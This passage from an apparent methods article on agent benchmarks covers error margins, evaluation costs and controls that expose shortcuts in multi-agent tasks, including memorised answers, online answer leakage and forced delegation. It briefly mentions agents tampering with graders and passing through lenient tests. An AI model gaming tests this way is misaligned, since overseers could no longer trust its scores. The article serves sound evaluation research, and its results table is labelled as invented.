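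Repeated runs show how consistent an agent is. Microsoft ran each ThinkingBox task 20 times per model. GPT-5.4 passed 65.36% of all runs. It passed 91.12% of the tasks at least once, but only 25.25% in all 20 runs. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 each passed about 38% of their runs, but Kimi solved more tasks at least once (84% against 70%), while Claude solved more in all 20 (14% against 3%). A user who can check the results and try again might prefer Kimi, while one who needs a reliable agent might prefer Claude.

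Repeated runs are a poor substitute for more tasks, however, because tasks differ in difficulty. With *r* runs per task, the margin becomes:

margin = 1.96 × √((*B* + *V*/*r*) / *n*)

*B* is the variance in the chance of success between tasks, and *V* is the variance in results between runs of the same task. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on ten tasks and a 10% chance on ten others, so that *B* is 0.16 and *V* is 0.09. Going from one run per task to five reduces the margin of error only from 22 points to 18.5, and no number of runs could bring it below 17.5. Running 100 different tasks once each would reduce it to about 10.

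Repeats are more useful when the question is only about these 20 tasks, for example whether a new harness improves results on them. The margin for each harness's score then no longer includes *B*, and five runs reduce it from 13 points to 6.

SWE-Marathon calculates its error bars as if five runs on each of 20 projects were 100 independent results. At a 30% pass rate, this gives a 95% margin of error of 9 percentage points. If an agent always passed some projects and always failed the others, the repeat runs would add no information, and the margin for estimating its pass rate on similar projects would be 20 points. The real margin is probably between the two.

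A *paired comparison* gives two agents the same tasks and uses only the tasks where their results differ. On Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-6 Astra solved 37 of 77 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 32, a lead of 6.5 percentage points. If the two had attempted different sets of tasks, the margin of error on that lead would be 16 points. Pairing could reduce it to about 7 points if their results differed on as few tasks as those scores allow.

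Even then, the lead could be luck. GPT-6 Astra solved six more of the reconstruction tasks and one fewer of the others, so the most one-sided split possible among tasks that only one agent solved is six to one. Two equally good agents would produce a split at least that uneven one time in eight. With twice as many tasks and a split of 12 to 2, the chance would be about 1 in 77. The same calculation works for comparing a team with a single agent, and benchmark developers should publish the result of every task so that others can do it.

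### What a full evaluation costs

One run of all 77 tasks costs an estimated $285 with Hunyuan hy4 and $30,581 with GPT-6 Astra. These estimates use list prices and leave out the usual discounts for rereading stored text, so the real bills would be lower. Desai and colleagues estimate that a full SWE-Marathon evaluation costs tens of thousands of dollars, and they recommend running it only occasionally.

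At GPT-6 Astra's average of $397 per task, 385 tasks would cost about $153,000. Separating the effect of a team from that of its harness takes three set-ups, each tested once with equal money and once with equal time, so the six evaluations would cost more than $900,000. Pairing would reduce the number of tasks needed, but a small difference between a team and a single agent would still be expensive to detect.

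Partial credit can narrow the margin of error, because scores between 0 and 1 usually vary less than passes and failures. If scores had a standard deviation of 0.3, the margin for 20 tasks would be 13 points instead of 22. But that margin would apply to the average credit rather than the pass rate.

Stopping runs early would save more. On Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, the first hour accounted for 18% of the spending and 58% of the solutions. Each later step costs more because the model rereads a longer history. At least 83% of every model's spending went on tasks it never solved. A test of long runs can't stop every run after an hour, but a builder could continue only a random sample of the unfinished ones and use the results to estimate how many of the others would have succeeded.

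Good tasks are also slow to make. Eleven people wrote SWE-Marathon's 20 projects, and each project needed a reference solution, hidden tests and a search for exploits. In the study of judges, the 24 agent runs cost only $14.36, but the human grading budget limited the study to 24 of the 100 available tasks. Li and colleagues generated their 30 reconstruction tasks from a common recipe, which is faster, but we may learn less from similar tasks than from the same number of unrelated ones.

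Automatic grader-writing is not yet reliable enough to solve this problem. Zhang and colleagues built a grader-writing system that did better than seven general-purpose coding harnesses using the same model, but on Terminal-Bench its graders still accepted only 45% of the reference solutions.

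## Correct results without decomposition: shortcuts and the controls that expose them

An agent can complete a migration correctly, and deserve to pass, without needing to divide the job. A *shortcut* is a way to get a correct result without using the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. Tampering with the grader is a separate problem because it makes wrong work pass. Each of the eight shortcuts below has a control that can expose it.

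| Shortcut | Control | Sign of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| One script does every step | State a cap of a few turns | The agent still passes |
| The whole input fits in one context | Vary the input size against the window size | A team leads only when the input outgrows the window |
| String matching replaces reading | Reword the text but keep the answers | The score falls |
| The model remembers the answer or finds it online | Use new or private material, offline | The score falls |
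| The prompt or harness supplies the plan | Remove hints and examples | The score falls |
| Extra attempts look like teamwork | Allow independent attempts with the same compute | They do as well as the team |
| The orchestrator could do everything alone | Disable delegation | The score stays the same |
| The agent has learned the generator's template | Test on dependency graphs of a new shape | The score falls |

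### Tasks that are smaller than they look

If the new library in the migration had only renamed its functions, one script could have ported all eight modules. Capping the number of turns exposes such tasks, as it did in the audit by Huang and colleagues. Counting turns without a cap does little to identify them, since 96 of the 170 tasks that took their model 6 to 10 turns needed only one turn.

A document that looks long may still fit in one context window. *PEEK* (2026), which presents a memory aid for agents, tried to adapt a set of questions about short stories and essays. The texts averaged only about 5,600 tokens, so a model could read a whole text and answer in one call, without the memory aid. Gandhi and colleagues trained their agents with a small window, but tested them on Oolong-Real with a window of 256,000 tokens and documents of up to 220,000. The lone agent could have loaded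 any of these documents in full, so its low score doesn't show that the test required delegation.

Zhang and colleagues used a better design. They compared GPT-5 with and without recursive calls on inputs shorter and longer than its 272,000-token window. If recursion helps only on the longer inputs, the benefit probably comes from overcoming the window limit. If it also helps on the shorter ones, something else must contribute.

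An input far larger than the context window doesn't necessarily require a team of agents. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, stored long inputs as files that a single agent could search and read in parts. They kept its context to roughly 16,000 to 50,000 tokens. When the context filled up, the agent summarised its progress and continued from the summary in a fresh context, a method called *compaction*. On seven long-input benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 0.4 points lower and 40 points higher this way than with the full text in context. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1 to 31 points higher. Some of these gains may come from the command-line tools, which can count and search more reliably than a model reading the full text.

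In a more extreme test, the agent had to start a fresh context after every action. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.5 scored 70.2% this way and 70.0% with its full history, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 84.4% with its full history to 82.4%. Getting a fresh context is one of the main reasons to delegate, but a lone agent can evidently get much the same benefit from compaction. A single-agent baseline that doesn't allow compaction will therefore make delegation look more useful than it is.

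The agents read and wrote hardly more text when the document was longer, so the answers to most of the questions probably depended on a small part of it. Questions that depend on most of the input would test delegation better. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used a task that requires comparing nearly all pairs of entries.

Agents can also avoid reading by matching strings. Lumer and Paul describe an earlier coding agent that pulled answers out of long documents with regular expressions (text-search patterns). This may be a sensible way to do the job, but it doesn't show that the agent can divide up the reading. Rewording the entries so that no fixed pattern finds the answers would distinguish agents that read from agents that only match strings. In the migration, an agent could guess that `open_file` has become `file_open` without consulting the documentation, so the new names should not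 be guessable from the old ones.

### Answers that models remember

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from public Python projects, so the correct repairs are public too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the reference repair or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, recalled the new line of code and where it went. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The test shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't measure how much this raised their scores.

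To estimate the effect, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, disguised the programs without changing their behaviour. They renamed files and functions (Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), reworded the task, reordered definitions and rewrote code near the repair. Together, these changes lowered the success rates of three models by 6.0 to 11.2 percentage points. A fourth model, tested on 300 tasks chosen for the strongest evidence of leakage, lost 14.4 points.

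Renaming caused most of the drop, while rewording the task made little difference. Agents spent more than 80% of the additional actions exploring the program. In one Django repair, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 to arrive at the same fix. This matters for tests of decomposition because a model that has memorised the program's layout can skip a step like the migration's survey.

Remembered answers don't explain the whole drop. A programmer who knows Django well would also lose time if someone renamed everything in it, and a name like `LedgerSuite` is misleading even to a newcomer. To test whether the disguise itself makes tasks harder, Chen and colleagues applied it to 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) with or without the disguise. However, the disguise had reduced its successes on SWE-bench Verified by about a quarter, and a proportional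 loss here would be only four or five tasks, a difference that chance could hide.

*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) removed suspect tasks instead of disguising them. The researchers gave a model the beginnings of distinctive pieces of code from a project and checked whether it could complete them exactly. If it succeeded often enough, they checked whether the reference repair was still in the project at the model's training cutoff. Without the flagged tasks, the success rates of the ten best submissions fell by more than a fifth on tasks of medium difficulty. The remaining tasks might also be harder for other reasons, since they involve different repairs from the flagged ones.

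The loss shrank from 40% for 2023 models to 5% for 2025 models, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that newer models generalise better. Chen and colleagues still found sizeable losses in newer models, perhaps because their disguise stops models from recognising the whole program as well as from recalling the repair.

*SWE Atlas* (2026) describes an easier check, which compares agents' passing solutions with the reference solutions. The two were not similar enough to suggest copying. This is only weak evidence against memorisation, because a model can reproduce the idea behind a memorised repair in different code.

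Another control is to withhold the material the answer should depend on. In *DSGym*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave five models data-analysis questions without the data files. Average accuracy fell by only 40.5% on one benchmark and 44.4% on another. They then removed every task that at least three of the five models solved without the data. This filter removes tasks that models can solve by lucky guesses or general knowledge, as well as by memorised answers, so it is useful even for new tasks.

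### Answers that agents find online

An agent with web access can look up a benchmark's answers even if it hasn't memorised them. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the searches of Tongyi DeepResearch, an open research agent, on six medical benchmarks. On MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent opened pages containing both the question and its answer for about 24% of questions. It answered 95% of these questions correctly, and excluding them would lower its MedMCQA score from 87% to about 85%.

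Wang and colleagues estimate that scores were inflated by at most 4%, on questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Their detector found an exposed answer for only three of those 149 questions, which could account for at most 2 percentage points. The rest may come from differences in difficulty between the questions they compared.

Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from another medical exam benchmark. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaked answers can't have raised its score much. Frequent exposure to leaked answers therefore doesn't always inflate scores much, but it does make it impossible to tell from a correct answer whether the agent did any research.

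Restricting the search to reputable sources does not reliably prevent answer leakage. Valyu, a commercial research agent, found no leaked answers on the same exam questions, probably because it searches curated sources such as the medical database PubMed. But on questions written from PubMed articles, its leakage rate was 78%. A benchmark's offline collection has to contain what the agent needs but leave out pages that state the answer.

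### Plans that come with the task

In MS-Eval, Ding and colleagues give the orchestrator rules and worked examples for delegation, so some of its success may come from following these instructions rather than finding a good plan. The agent delegated too often when the harness instead required it to consult a planning subagent before starting.

The control is to remove this advice and run the same tasks again. The agent still needs to know how to start a subagent and what tools the subagent will have, or the test would measure whether it can work out an unfamiliar tool. The task should state the goal without listing the parts. If the score falls sharply, the agent could carry out a plan but not make one.

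An agent can also learn a plan from training tasks that all come from one generator. Gandhi and colleagues' hard crafting tasks were deeper than the training tasks but had the same form, so an agent that had learned "one subagent per ingredient" could do well at any depth.

To test for this, a builder could keep some shapes of dependency graph out of training entirely. For example, agents might train on tree-shaped jobs, then be tested on jobs where several branches need the same result, or where failing a late test means returning to an earlier step. The new jobs should have about the same total work and sequential depth as the old ones. Otherwise a lower score could just mean that the new jobs are harder.

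### Why forcing agents to delegate proves little

Suppose an orchestrator gives the entire migration to each of five subagents and keeps whichever version passes the visible tests. If each subagent independently succeeds 30% of the time, at least one succeeds in about 83% of runs (1 − 0.7⁵). This looks like teamwork, but the orchestrator hasn't divided the task. A single agent would do equally well with five independent attempts and the same tests to choose between them.

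The orchestrator may also be able to do the whole task itself. SwarmBench prevents this by making it delegate all the work, even on tasks that one agent would do better alone. If a single agent succeeded 80% of the time and the forced team 60%, the benchmark score would be 60% and wouldn't show the 20-point loss.

Forced delegation is still a reasonable way to compare how well two orchestrators write instructions and combine results. To find out whether delegation was useful, a benchmark has to run the same model on the same tasks with delegation forbidden, optional and required. If only some of the tasks suit a team, an agent with good judgement should do best when delegation is optional. If it does no better with optional delegation than with none, its decisions to delegate have not improved its results, though they may have saved time.

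### Testing the library migration

The controls work best in an order that puts cheap tests of the task before expensive tests of the team. For the migration, a benchmark builder could proceed as follows:

1. Tell a lone agent that it has only three turns. If it passes, add changes in the library's behaviour that an agent can discover only by running the program.
2. Let a lone agent compact its context and read files in parts. Run it on versions with 8 and 80 modules, using both a small and a large context window. If it does equally well throughout, memory limits give it no reason to delegate.
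3. Change the function names in both libraries so that similar names no longer show which call replaces which.
4. Use a private library and disconnect the internet. Then run the agent without the documentation and discard the task if it still passes.
5. Remove any suggestion that the job needs a survey or should be divided by module.
6. Give lone agents the team's total compute for several independent attempts, and choose one result using the same visible tests.
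7. Disable delegation but keep the team's other tools, total compute and time limit.
8. Repeat the comparison on programs with other dependency graphs, such as one in which each port needs the result of the one before.

These steps can show that delegation helped, but a team might gain from any sensible division of the work. To test how well the team chose its division, the builder should also run it with a fixed plan of one subagent per module.

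The table shows invented results for three agents on a large set of migrations that passed the first four steps. Every set-up has the same compute.

| Set-up | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team, with hints and examples | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Team, without hints | 66% | 45% | 69% |
| Delegation disabled | 40% | 40% | 68% |
| Independent attempts | 46% | 46% | 71% |
| Fixed plan, one subagent per module | 50% | 50% | 62% |
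| Team, without hints, new graph shapes | 62% | 37% | 67% |

All three agents score 70% in the set-up a benchmark would normally report, but only Agent A shows skill at decomposition. Without hints, its team beats independent attempts by 20 percentage points and the fixed plan by 16, and the team does nearly as well on new graph shapes. The builder would also need to repeat the single-agent runs on the new shapes, since a single agent might find those programs easier to migrate.

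Agent B can follow a plan but has trouble making one. Without hints, its team does slightly worse than independent attempts. Agent C is a strong programmer, and delegating barely improves its success rate. Its team might still finish sooner, so the builder should compare finishing times before concluding that delegation was useless.

Agent A's 20-point lead over independent attempts would have a margin of error of about 30 points with 20 different migrations in each set-up, and about 13 points with 100.

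### How valid tasks stop being valid

A task can pass every control with one model and fail them with another. Suppose the program and the library's documentation come to 300,000 tokens. They would not fit in Claude Opus 4.5's context window of 200,000 tokens, but they would fit in GPT-5.6 Sol's window of about 1.05 million. Loading everything doesn't guarantee that a model will use it well, but the task no longer forces the agent to divide the reading.

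The task could still test whether an agent saves money. Belcak and colleagues found that generating text with three open models cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a window of 256,000 tokens as with one of 16,000. But compaction also keeps contexts short, so the comparison should again include a lone agent that can use it.

Stronger models make the benefit of delegation harder to detect from success rates, even when the input stays too large. If a lone agent's success rate on the migration rises from 40% to 95%, a team can add at most 5 points. Tests that once showed a large benefit would then show almost none, even if the orchestrator planned as well as before. A large benefit could then appear only in time or cost.

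A benchmark's faults also matter more when scores are high. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of longer programming tasks, the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. OpenAI had recommended the benchmark as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but then estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reported that OpenAI withdrew the recommendation on 8 July 2026. Most failures could still reflect a lack of ability when models failed three-quarters of the tasks, but at a pass rate of 80.3%, broken tasks could account for nearly all the remaining failures.

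Some of the successes are suspicious too. OpenAI's automated review found 27.4% of the 731 tasks broken, including 4.1% whose tests were too lenient. A model that passed every sound task and every lenient one would score 76.7%. The best model scored higher, so it must have passed at least 26 tasks that the review had marked as broken for other reasons, such as tests for requirements missing from the instructions. It may have guessed or remembered those requirements, or the review may have been wrong about some tasks.

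Larger tasks can restore some of the difficulty. A task with eighty modules instead of eight would again exceed many context windows, but a script that can port eight modules can probably port eighty. New material also stops being new once a model trains on it. A builder therefore needs to repeat the turn-cap, context-window and single-agent runs for each new model, and the memory checks whenever the training cutoff changes. When publishing scores, the builder should report which model and date those checks cover.
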